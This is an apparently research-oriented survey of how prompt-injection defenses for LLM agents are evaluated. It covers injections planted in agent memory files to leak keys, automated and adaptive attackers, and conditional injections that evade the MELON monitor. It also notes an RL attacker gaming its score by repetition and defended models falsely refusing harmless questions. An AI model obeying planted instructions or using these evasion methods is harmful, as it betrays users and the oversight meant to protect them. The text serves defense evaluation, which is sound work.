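A known technique used in a new tool is a different problem from a new technique. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, a company's account of a competition it ran with UC Berkeley, groups 1,433 winning attacks by their form. The same technique gets a fake executive approval past an expense agent and inflates an order fiftyfold on an industrial supply agent, though the tool, goal and vocabulary differ. If a developer trained a defense on the expense agent and tested it on the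 supply agent, a good result would be evidence that the defense carries over to new tools, but not that it stops new techniques.

A defense may still do worse in a new tool, even against an attack technique it has seen. Liu found that detectors depend heavily on the form of their inputs. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), which covers 37 real applications and 143,745 queries, found that real applications were more vulnerable than those used in research.

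Attacks that combine techniques are also harder to classify as new. Damianakis and Psounis report that the median injection template in curated collections spans two PIAtlas classes and three techniques. To withhold one technique, a developer must therefore remove every training example that contains it, including those filed under another name. A test attack that combines the withheld technique with two familiar ones is only partly new, and a defense may stop it by recognizing the familiar parts.

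### Injections that act in a later session

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as files with a user's preferences or a project's rules. An injection that reaches these files can affect later tasks. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares this to stored cross-site scripting, a web attack in which malicious code saved in a site's data affects later visitors.

Gadgil and colleagues built a workspace for a fictional software engineer. The agent loads some of the workspace's files automatically at the start of every session and reads others only if it decides to. They planted instructions with three kinds of goal: exposing a private key, using a tool without authorization and favoring a brand. They tested Anthropic's Claude Code with two models and OpenAI's Codex with two others.

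Some experiments had one session, with a harmless task that could trigger the planted instruction. Others had three sessions, and in the middle one the agent did an unrelated task and might reorganize its notes. Besides the attack success rate, Gadgil and colleagues recorded the persistence rate, the share of trials in which the planted text was still in the files at the end. Planted instructions could influence both current and future sessions, though the rates varied substantially by model, goal and sequence of attacks.

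Getting the text into memory was much harder, since outside content rarely caused an agent to overwrite its own memory files. The experiments start after this step, which users may sometimes take for the attacker by copying a configuration file from a public repository. Gadgil and colleagues paired each goal with a different file, so their success rates can't show which goal is the most dangerous.

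AgentDojo's check runs when the agent finishes one task, so it misses attacks that take effect later. A defense can miss them too. Chang and colleagues discuss a documented attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory and explain that a defense may restrict what untrusted sources can cause without controlling what the agent saves. The agent may later treat a saved instruction as trusted guidance. A stored injection can therefore be new to a defense even if its wording, technique and goal are familiar.

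### A larger collection of attacks and a weaker defense

Developers often harden an agent by running an automated attacker against it, keeping the injections that work and retraining the agent on them. In the PIPETTE study of November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested whether a larger collection of these injections gives a better defense. They ran two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*). They then retrained the model separately on each attacker's collection and tested both versions on three attacks that neither had seen.

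| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 385 (68.75%) | 187 (33.39%) |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks hijacked after retraining, under the most effective unseen attack | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The version trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack in three of the four setups the team tried. PISmith's collection also covered twice as many tasks, so a lack of task variety cannot explain the result. The researchers attribute it at least partly to repeated techniques. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse that trick across tasks, so the retrained model sees thousands of versions of a few tricks.

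Both attackers had safeguards meant to ensure variety, but these measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *PISmith* (2026) describes an entropy term that keeps the attacker's output from becoming too predictable, but paraphrases can be unpredictable too. Rewarding an attacker for success encourages it to satisfy such a check by rewording something that already works, because a new technique may fail.

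The comparison has several limits. The team chose the 40 test tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so the percentages describe known weak spots, not typical use. With only 40 tasks, a difference of eight is also statistically uncertain. The two attackers differ in more than the variety of their output. And by the researchers' measure, both collections stopped gaining much variety early in training. Repetition is therefore a plausible problem for both, but this does not by itself explain why PISmith's was worse.

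### Coverage of strategies

An earlier paper from the same three universities, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct evidence. He, Wang and colleagues added injections generated by RL-Hammer to a training set of fixed attacks. The generated injections clustered around two templates. After training, the model's average ASR on unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, which alone would suggest that the defense generalized, but ASR on one unseen family, from InjecAgent, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Clean utility fell from 61.9% to 49.5%.

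He et al. attribute the failure to poor coverage of strategies, meaning ways of presenting the attacker's task as something the agent ought to do. Counting different strings does not measure this coverage, because rewording an injection slightly can leave its strategy unchanged. Comparing embeddings is less sensitive to exact wording, but it still measures similarity in meaning. Two injections about the same payment may have similar embeddings even if they use different strategies, and the same strategy may produce dissimilar embeddings when one injection is about a payment and another is about a calendar.

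Their alternative is to compare descriptions of the strategies. A language model reads each injection and writes a short explanation of how it works, which an embedding model converts into a vector *x*. A dictionary *V* contains vectors for known strategies. The program then looks for weights *z* that minimize

½‖x − Vz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the error in reconstructing *x* from the known strategies. The second penalizes large weights and pushes most weights to zero, so only a few strategies remain in the explanation. A language model then judges how completely those few account for the new injection, and the attacker gets more reward when they account for it poorly. The attacker should no longer get any reward for changing capital letters, although the result now depends on how well language models describe and judge strategies.

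To test this, He and colleagues ran RL-Hammer with and without the extra reward. They divided each run into five phases, trained a new defense on the injections from each phase, and measured the ASR of an attack family kept out of training against each defense. Without the reward, ASR rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last, and the injections grew more similar to known strategies. With the reward, ASR fell from 50% to 20%, and the injections grew less similar to known strategies. These trends support the explanation, but the two runs differed by 30 points in the first phase and by only five in the last.

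PIPETTE also rewards its attacker for finding techniques it has not found before. It trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Zorz reports that against agents trained this way, the attacks supplied with AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, while attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more clean tasks than the original (64.95% versus 61.86%).

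Varied attacks may not account for most of the improvement. In He and colleagues' earlier experiment, adding reasoning about the user's task to ordinary training cut the attack success rate on unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%. This reasoning refers to the user's request, the one thing the attacker cannot rewrite, so it may carry over to new techniques better than any set of training examples does.

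### Surface cues

If a defense recognizes attacks by an incidental feature, it should also react to harmless text with that feature. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested this by changing one feature of harmless prompts at a time. In one experiment they put two unrelated exam questions in the same prompt and counted how often the model refused each. These are the results for questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

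| Model | Training | Refused first question | Refused second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | No defense | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | No defense | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Neither question was an attack, but the defended models had apparently learned to distrust whatever came later in a prompt, where the injection often appeared in training examples. Li and colleagues also found that inserting a single word common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%, while inserting control words did not. In addition, they found that accuracy on unfamiliar topics fell by up to 40%.

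These experiments measure false refusals, not missed attacks. They show that the defended models use surface cues, but a model could distrust the end of a prompt and still recognize an injection at the beginning by other means. Some cues, such as position, are also fairly easy to remove. Li and colleagues tested the original SecAlign, whereas Chen and colleagues varied the injection's position when they trained Meta-SecAlign. Akhi's filter is clearer evidence that one cue can cause both kinds of error, because it went from missing encoded attacks to flagging harmless encoded text.

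### Which types the benchmarks contain

A developer can test only on the types of attack that a benchmark includes. Chang and colleagues classify attacks along nine dimensions, each with two categories. These dimensions describe the user's task and the system as well as the injected text.

| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted source |
| Fragmentation | One payload or several |
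| Visibility | Visible to the user or hidden |
| Interpretability | Directly readable, or needs translation or decoding |
| Conditionality | Unconditional, or acts only if a condition holds |
| Agent state | Leaves the agent's stored state alone or changes it |
| Topic | Unrelated or related to the user's request |
| Intended effect | Changes which tools the agent uses, or only the content |
| Original task | Disrupts the user's task or preserves it |

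Chang and colleagues applied this scheme to nine public benchmarks and found that most cover only a small part of it. The scheme's nine dimensions give 144 pairs of categories, and about 19 of those pairs (13%) appear in no test case, even with all nine benchmarks combined. They then generated variants of 40 cases from AgentDojo's office workspace to fill chosen gaps, and some variants succeeded where the originals had failed.

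None of these dimensions is technique in the narrower sense, so a benchmark could fill all 144 pairs using one hand-written template. PIAtlas sorts 34 techniques into six classes. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the agent benchmarks commonly used to test defenses include only two to four of these classes. Attackers facing a live defense used structural spoofing (imitating the layout of messages or conversations), obfuscation and social engineering far more often than the curated collections do.

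An ASR is an average, so it can fall a long way while most attack methods still work. Damianakis and Psounis give an example from ASPIRE, a testing system that counts unique vulnerabilities, each a combination of a method, a consequence and an environment. Of three defenses, PIGuard lowered ASR the most but removed only 12.5% of the unique vulnerabilities. MELON removed 18.8% and spotlighting 7.3%. None reduced the number of attack methods that worked at least once.

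### From several unseen types to all of them

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over outside content. They deliberately left whole types of attack out of the training data, including jailbreaks and injections in tool results. When tested on these attacks, the model resisted them better than a model without the training, which the researchers took as a sign that it had learned the general ranking. They warned that it was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

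Withholding some threats from training was a better test than a random split, but those threats were new in different ways. An injection in a tool result can use the same technique as the web-page injections in the training data and differ only in where it appears. A jailbreak comes from a different attacker and often uses a different technique.

Later results cast doubt on the general conclusion, although they come from other models. Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can outweigh its role tag inside a model. Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes their conclusion that, without "genuine role perception", defense will remain a game of whack-a-mole. SecAlign's history raises similar doubts. Damianakis and Psounis note that its developers trained on two simple attack types and reported robustness to stronger, unseen ones, but that attackers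 later broke its successor, Meta-SecAlign.

The reasoning behind such reports is that if a defense resists attack types A, B and C without having been trained on them, it has probably learned something general and will resist D. Results on A, B and C would fairly estimate the defense's *average* performance if the three were a random sample of the types attackers might use, but developers choose them from known attacks, often from the same few benchmarks. The types may also share a cue, such as imperative sentences, in which case three successes are little more informative than one. The number of types depends on the taxonomy, since a developer can turn one success into three by dividing a type into three subtypes.

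Even a random sample would not settle whether a defense is secure, because attackers choose the type. Suppose there are 20 types, a defense resists 18 of them, and a tester picks 3 at random. The chance that the defense resists all three is

(18 × 17 × 16) / (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 72%.

The defense will usually pass, yet an attacker who tries all 20 types will find the two that work. Damianakis and Psounis state the general point as an inequality. If *R*(*c*) is the share of cases in which a defense survives the best attack of class *c*, *S* is the set of classes in the test and *C* is the set of all classes, then

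min *R*(*c*) over *S* ≥ min *R*(*c*) over *C*.

The test overstates worst-case robustness unless it includes the weakest class.

Including that class in a test is not enough if the test covers it poorly. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an attacker that could use any technique in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts per scenario. When testers restricted the attacker to imitating turns in a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same technique, but its search did not fully exploit it.

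## Adaptive attacks: attacks built against the defense under test

An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense under test. The idea comes from research on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it as an attack constructed after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defense works and limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defense, the tester has to attack again, taking the change into account. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to scoring a model on its test data, since both should come after the last design decision.

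Some papers use "adaptive" more loosely. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses it for attacks that change the injected text over one or more rounds depending on the model's response. Such an attack adapts to the model, and a tester could run it with no defense in place. In the stricter sense, the attacker adapts the attack to the defense, using knowledge of its design or feedback from the defended agent.

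Several other kinds of attack appear in defense papers, and a low ASR means something different for each:

| Attack | Where the attacker gets feedback | What is fitted to the defense | What a low ASR may mean instead of a strong defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Nowhere | Nothing | The texts are weak or familiar |
| Optimized on an undefended model, then replayed | The undefended model | Nothing | The defense blocks only the wording that works without it |
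| Generic optimized | Usually the defended agent | At most the wording | The method does not suit this defense |
| Adaptive | The defended agent, where the threat model allows it | The wording, and often the method | The tester did not try hard enough |

Generic optimized attacks and adaptive attacks overlap, because an existing attack will fit its wording to a defense if it gets feedback from the defended agent, even when nobody has changed the method. Nasr and colleagues complain that developers who do test with optimization usually run a published method unchanged and with a small budget. One such method is GCG, which uses a model's gradients to search for effective strings.

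### Image classifiers in 2018 and 2020

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. An attacker with white-box access finds one by following the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine had argued that their defense would withstand white-box attackers.

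Seven of the nine defenses worked by making the gradient useless, for instance by transforming the image at random or by adding a step that has no gradient. Standard attacks then failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. Athalye and colleagues approximated the missing gradients and defeated six of these defenses completely and the seventh in part.

One of the seven defenses re-encoded each pixel in a form that blocks gradients. Its developers combined it with adversarial training (training the classifier on attacked images) and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that result with the developers' attack, but a new attack of their own cut accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at around 50%. The encoding had therefore raised the reported score while making the classifier less robust, because the attack used in training was too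 weak for the classifier to learn much from it.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses that developers tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defenses and circumvented every one, though almost all had been tested this way. The developers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

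The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense, without considering what it should target in the new one. Others had built attacks too complicated to work. One of these attacks had to satisfy four objectives at once, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first outweighed the others. Their own simpler attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on a standard set of small images and never triggered the detector.

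Tramèr and colleagues regard old attacks, including adaptive attacks on other defenses, as only a sanity check, because a weak defense can stop any particular attack. They also doubted that any automated tool could replace tailoring attacks by hand. The best tool available at the time had been used on four of the defenses they studied, and it only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely.

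### Why a low static score does not establish security

The argument for adaptive testing of prompt-injection defenses is the same as for image classifiers:

1. A claim that a defense is secure covers every attacker that the threat model allows.
2. Real attackers respond to defenses, so the threat model should allow attackers who do.
3. A fixed set of attacks, written without regard to the defense, contains no response to it.
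4. A low ASR on that set therefore does not support the claim.

The first premise follows from what "secure" means. Athalye and colleagues describe an asymmetry in which an attacker needs to show only one way past a defense, while a defender has to show that there is none. The premise doesn't apply to a narrower claim, such as that a filter blocks the templates supplied with AgentDojo, and a static test is enough to support that claim.

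The second premise is about people's behavior, so it needs evidence. An attacker whose planted email has no effect can send a different one, and can often read the paper that describes the defense. In Damianakis and Psounis's comparison, attackers facing a live defense favored different techniques from those in the curated collections, which also fits the premise. None of this shows how many criminals adapt their attacks.

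The third premise is true almost by definition, although a fixed attack can still beat a defense by luck. Static tests are therefore useful for rejecting defenses. If a hand-written template gets through half the time, that result is enough to show that the defense is poor, without an adaptive attack.

"Does not support" is slightly too strong for the conclusion, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose that one proposed defense in ten would hold against a capable attacker. Those that would hold always pass a static test, but so do nine in ten of the others. Among the defenses that pass, the share that would hold is

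0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 11%.

The test has raised the developer's confidence from 10% to 11%. If only two in ten of the weak defenses survived an adaptive test, the share would be

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%.

The adaptive test is much more informative, but a defense that passes it may still be weak. Nasr and colleagues similarly say that an experiment cannot prove a defense robust, and that the most researchers can do is try hard to break the defense and fail.

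### Unsophisticated attackers and unlimited effort

One objection is that most attackers are not researchers. Many will copy an injection from the internet, and a filter that recognizes familiar wording will stop them. Nasr and colleagues concede that filters, though limited, are useful because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

The objection justifies using such filters, but not calling them secure. It also assumes that unskilled people can send only weak attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, the attacker had to find a single text that worked across many users' conversations. Producing a highly successful text against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. One skilled person could write such a text for any number of unskilled people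 to send.

Another objection is that no real attacker has unlimited time and computing power. Athalye and colleagues reply that capping the attacker's computation is not meaningful, because a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues make a similar comparison with cryptography, where an attack can require more computation than anyone could ever perform. A defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors does not offer that level of protection.

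This reply works for strict claims of security, but some developers claim only to make attacks take more effort. Shi and colleagues say that most improvements in AI security work this way, and that is worth having. These developers still need an adaptive test, because a static test does not measure how much effort an attacker would need. Published re-tests also used limited effort. When Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded on AgentDojo, the median number of tries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the defense and the model. Ma and colleagues deliberately used a low-budget attacker with few tries, and found that some defenses, especially system-level ones, still gave protection.

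### Eight defenses on small agents

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses across two agents, using 100 cases drawn at random from InjecAgent. In half the cases, the attacker wanted the agent to do direct harm, such as making a payment, and in the other half to find private data and send it out. One agent ran on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, with written instructions for using tools. The other ran on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained to call tools, and only six of the defenses applied to it.

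Zhan and colleagues tested eight defenses: ProtectAI's filter, a language model acting as a filter, a filter for improbable text, a warning in the prompt, delimiters, sandwiching, paraphrasing of the outside text, and further training on attacks that the model had resisted. They assumed the attacker had white-box access to both the agent and the defense. They kept the attacker's instruction and searched for extra text to place beside it, adapting the search's goal to each defense. Against a filter, for example, the text also had to make the filter classify the tool's output as harmless.

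Before any optimization, the attacks succeeded in 56% of cases against the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. Most of the defenses lowered these rates, and the further training cut Vicuna's to 12%. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense on both agents. ProtectAI's filter detected 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adaptive attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent.

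These comparisons change two things at once, since the adaptive attacks are both optimized and fitted to the defense. The Llama agent shows how much optimization alone might matter: ASR went from 9% with no defense to more than 50% with one, so the attacks had become stronger in general. For two defenses, Zhan and colleagues separated the effects by also replaying text that they had optimized against the undefended agent:

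| Defense | Agent | ASR, replayed text | ASR, adaptive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Filter for improbable text | Llama 3 | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama 3 | 8% | 54% |

Both sets of attacks used optimization, so the difference between the columns comes from fitting the attack to the defense. For example, ordinary gradient search tends to produce gibberish, which a filter for improbable text catches well, so the adaptive version used a method that produces more natural wording. A developer who had tried only the ordinary search could have accurately reported that the filter stopped about three-quarters of optimized attacks.

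The adaptive attacks did less well in a test on 16 AgentDojo cases. Optimization raised the number of successful attacks on the Llama agent from 1 to 9 with no defense, from 0 to 5 with a language model as filter, and from 1 to 7 with a warning in the prompt. Zhan and colleagues attribute the weaker results to AgentDojo's longer contexts, which average 3,823 tokens compared with 1,033 in InjecAgent. The filter seems to have helped somewhat, since 5 optimized attacks succeeded with it and 9 with no defense, but 16 cases are too few to be sure.

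The study has other limits. Both models were small even by the standards of the time. Zhan and colleagues attacked each defense only on its own, and they did not measure how much the defenses impaired ordinary use. Their attacks also targeted only the agent's first step, so they were less effective at the second step of data theft.

### Replayed and adaptive attacks on Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google compared replayed and adaptive attacks more fully. In their scenario, a user asks Gemini 2.0 to summarize a meeting invitation in which an attacker has planted text. The attacker wants the model to copy the user's passport number from earlier in the conversation into the calendar event. Shi and colleagues wrote synthetic conversations with different passport numbers, optimized the injections on some of them, and tested the injections on the others.

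Shi and colleagues used three automated attacks. In the first, one model proposes injections and a second suggests improvements. The second attack adds random tokens to an injection and keeps those that help. The third, TAP, explores a tree of rewordings. Shi and colleagues first optimized the injections against Gemini with no defense and replayed them against eight defenses. They then ran the attacks again with each defense in place. The table gives the highest ASR any of the three attacks reached.

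| Defense | Replayed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning placed after the outside text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Model reviews its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that sees the outside text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
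| Classifier that sees the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Six of the eight defenses did worse against the adaptive attacks than against the replayed ones. When each attack is counted separately, the adaptive version equaled or beat the replayed one in 16 of 24 comparisons. The average difference was smaller than in Zhan and colleagues' test, partly because many of the replayed attacks were already succeeding.

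Against the other two defenses, the adaptive attacks did worse than the old injection, in one case by more than 50 points. An attacker who knows about the defense can still replay the old injection, so the knowledge itself can't be a disadvantage. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model gives the search poor guidance, much like the useless gradients of 2018, so the search misses injections that would work. A tester who ran only the adaptive attacks would have concluded that the classifier in the seventh row let through 15% of attacks, when a replayed injection got through 68% of the time.

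Testers can guard against this by running both kinds of attack and counting the stronger attack's result. Athalye and colleagues recommend doing so for each input separately. A cruder version is to take the higher figure in each row of the table, which leaves only two defenses below 60%.

One of those two is a classifier that never sees the outside text. It receives the user's request and the agent's response and judges whether the request could explain the response, so the attacker cannot write to it directly. The other is the warning, which tells the model not to reveal private information. Both suit this scenario unusually well, because an agent asked to summarize a meeting has no reason to write a passport number anywhere. Shi and colleagues think both probably overfit to attacks that need only one extra tool call. They also note that users sometimes want an agent to share private data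 with someone they trust.

Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on successful injections from its automated attacks. Shi and colleagues first tested it by replaying 1,799 prompts with injections optimized against Gemini 2.0. These prompts involved tools that were not in the training data. ASR was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then attacked Gemini 2.5 directly. In the calendar scenario, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 100% on Gemini 2.0. In a similar scenario that used email, which the training had covered, TAP's success rate fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5.

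The training did help. The success rate of the attack that adds random tokens fell from 98.6% to 0% in the calendar scenario, and adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 lowered TAP's success rate to 6.2%. But Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness. The replayed prompts were a large test set with unfamiliar tools, which most developers would consider demanding, but they came from a search against a different model.

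### Twelve defenses

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tested twelve published defenses, ten against prompt injection and two (RPO and Circuit Breakers) against jailbreaks. They attacked each defense with the method they thought most likely to work, chosen from four families: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search, and human attackers in a competition.

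The three automated families share a loop in which the program proposes candidate texts, scores them against the defended system, and uses the promising ones to propose more. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes the texts, and the program updates the model's weights according to how well the texts score. Nasr and colleagues gave this model the method section of the defense's paper and wrote a scoring rule for each defense. In the search attack, the model's weights stay fixed, and the program shows the model a selection of earlier attempts with their scores. People adapted these automated attacks to the defenses, so the attacks contradict Tramèr and colleagues' warning about automation less directly than they might seem to.

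Most of the twelve defenses had near-zero ASRs in their original papers, but Nasr and colleagues got above 90% against most of them. The next table groups nine of them by family. Unless noted otherwise, the base model is Gemini 2.5 Pro, the earlier figure is the ASR Nasr and colleagues measured for AgentDojo's standard template, and the new figure is the ASR of their search attack.

| Family | Defense | Earlier figure | New figure |
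|---|---|---|---|
| None | No defense | 30% | 100% |
| Prompt-level | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt-level | Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Trained model | Meta-SecAlign (its own model) | 2%, from its developers | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Secret | MELON | 0% | 89% |
| Secret | Data Sentinel (reinforcement learning, another benchmark) | Almost no injections missed, from its developers | Bypassed in every case |

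The reinforcement-learning attack also succeeded against the remaining three defenses. Its success rate was 98% against RPO, a prompt-level defense, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, a trained model. Against StruQ, it succeeded in every case Nasr and colleagues tried. They checked successes by hand because the attacking model sometimes found ways to raise its score without a successful attack. Against StruQ, for instance, it learned to get a high score through repetition alone.

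Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses. They followed each original paper's procedure, so the benchmarks and goals differ, and they did not aim to rank the defenses. Even the rows that use both AgentDojo and Gemini differ slightly. For example, Protect AI's filter removed the secret that some injection tasks were meant to steal, and Nasr and colleagues left those tasks out of its score.

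It is safer to compare each defense with no defense. The template succeeded 30% of the time against undefended Gemini and 28% with spotlighting, so spotlighting did very little even in the static test. PIGuard did better, cutting the search attack's success rate from 100% to 71%, but it also stopped the agent from completing many ordinary tasks.

The results also depend on the base model. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the template never succeeded, with or without a defense. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defense and between 47% and 81% of the time with one, so the "above 90%" figure does not hold for any defense on this model. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would raise these rates. Spotlighting had the lowest rate, 47%, but they tested only 80 cases and saw large differences between repeated runs, so this result does not establish that spotlighting helps GPT-5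 Mini.

The choice of defenses also limits what the study can show. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar system-level defenses because, in most of the study's cases, those defenses fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, so the attack is certain to fail. Another re-test, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), did include a defense outside the model. An automated attacker revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to make a model reveal secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary application code that checked each response before the user received it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Checking a response for a secret is probably much easier than checking whether a payment is legitimate, but the result shows that a defense can withstand an adaptive test.

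### Data Sentinel: adaptive testing by the developers

Meta-SecAlign and most of the filters failed against a kind of attack that their training had not included. Data Sentinel's result is harder to explain, because its developers both trained and tested it against adaptive attacks.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) builds on known-answer detection, in which a detector model has to repeat a secret string while ignoring the suspect text. This method catches an injection only if the injection diverts the detector from repeating the string, so *DataSentinel* trains the detector to be more vulnerable to injections than an ordinary model. The training alternates between two steps. The first is a gradient-based search for injections that mislead the model doing the user's task but leave the detector able to repeat the string. The second updates the detector to catch those injections,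 and then the search starts again.

Under their strict threat model, the attacker knows the weights of both models and the wording of the detector's instruction, and can change the suspect text freely, but does not know the secret string, which the defender picks at random. In tests with seven user tasks, nine injected tasks and nine existing attacks, the false positive rate was close to zero and the false negative rate was at most 7%. Liu and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, and reported that the detector remained highly effective when the injected task differed from the user's. It did less well when the two tasks were the same and the attacker only wanted a wrong answer to the user's own question.

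Nasr and colleagues used two tasks from the same benchmark, judging whether a text is positive or negative and judging whether it is spam. The model's instructions gave it one task, and the attacker tried to make it do the other. They rewarded the reinforcement-learning attacker both for redirecting the model and for leaving the detector able to repeat its string. The attacker did badly at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and improved them quickly. By the end, it bypassed the detector in every case, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

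The successful text redefined the user's task instead of contradicting it, which may explain why the developers' tests missed it. Liu and colleagues had said that the detector was weaker when the injected task was the same as the user's. Nasr and colleagues used an injected task that differed from the user's, so their result contradicts the original claim, but the attacker succeeded by making one task look like a version of the other.

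The training method has a related weakness, because the detector learns to catch the injections that the search finds, and the search only approximates the strongest attack. Tramèr and colleagues had seen the same problem in image classifiers, where adversarial training with an attack that often failed to find adversarial examples left the model open to stronger attacks. A reinforcement-learning attacker that writes fluent text explores different attacks than a gradient-based search does, and the training did not prepare the detector for them.

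Data Sentinel's failure does not count against adaptive testing by developers. Liu and colleagues specified what the attacker knew and where the detector was weak, which made it easy for others to test their claim. But a defense "tested against adaptive attacks" may have faced only weak ones, so readers still have to ask how good the attacks were. The re-test covered two text-classification tasks and no agents, so it does not show how often the same approach would get an agent to misuse a tool.

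### MELON: a defense that relied on a secret

MELON looks for injections by comparing the agent's tool calls with those it makes in a second run on a neutral request. In the version Nasr and colleagues tested, that request is to summarize the tool outputs. The comparison catches an injection only if the injection has the same effect in both runs. The defense therefore depends on the attacker not knowing about the neutral request, because an attacker who knows about it can aim for an injection that acts only in the real run.

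Nasr and colleagues measured how much this secrecy protected MELON, using Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model. They first ran their search attack with no information about MELON, and it reached an ASR of 76%. The attack received feedback from the defended agent and, by chance, found injections that acted only in the real run. When they gave the attacker full knowledge of the paper and the code, it quickly found conditional injections, which behave differently depending on the task, and ASR rose to 95%.

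These rates correspond to about 61 and 76 successes in 80 cases. The same search had an ASR of 100% against the undefended model, so MELON stopped the attack in about 19 cases when the attacker knew nothing about it and in about 4 when the attacker knew everything. MELON therefore gave little protection even against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and most of that protection depended on secrecy.

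Data Sentinel and MELON rely on different kinds of secret. Data Sentinel uses a random string that the defender can replace at any time, like a cryptographic key, and the attacker succeeded without learning it. MELON's secret is part of its design, which became public when the paper appeared. Security engineers normally assume that attackers know the design and lack only the key, so under that assumption the relevant figure for MELON on this model is 95%.

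## How much the test attacker should know and how hard it should try

Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% or 95% of the time depending on what the attacker knew, so neither figure means much without its threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing image classifiers, counts the threat model as part of the defense. A threat model makes the developers' claim falsifiable. Without one, developers can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope, and a critic can trivially refute them by giving the attacker absurd powers, such as the ability to edit the model's weights.

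### What a threat model has to fix

The attacker's goal in prompt injection is usually clear because each injection task includes one. The attacker's knowledge and capabilities are harder to define because they cover at least four things that can vary separately.

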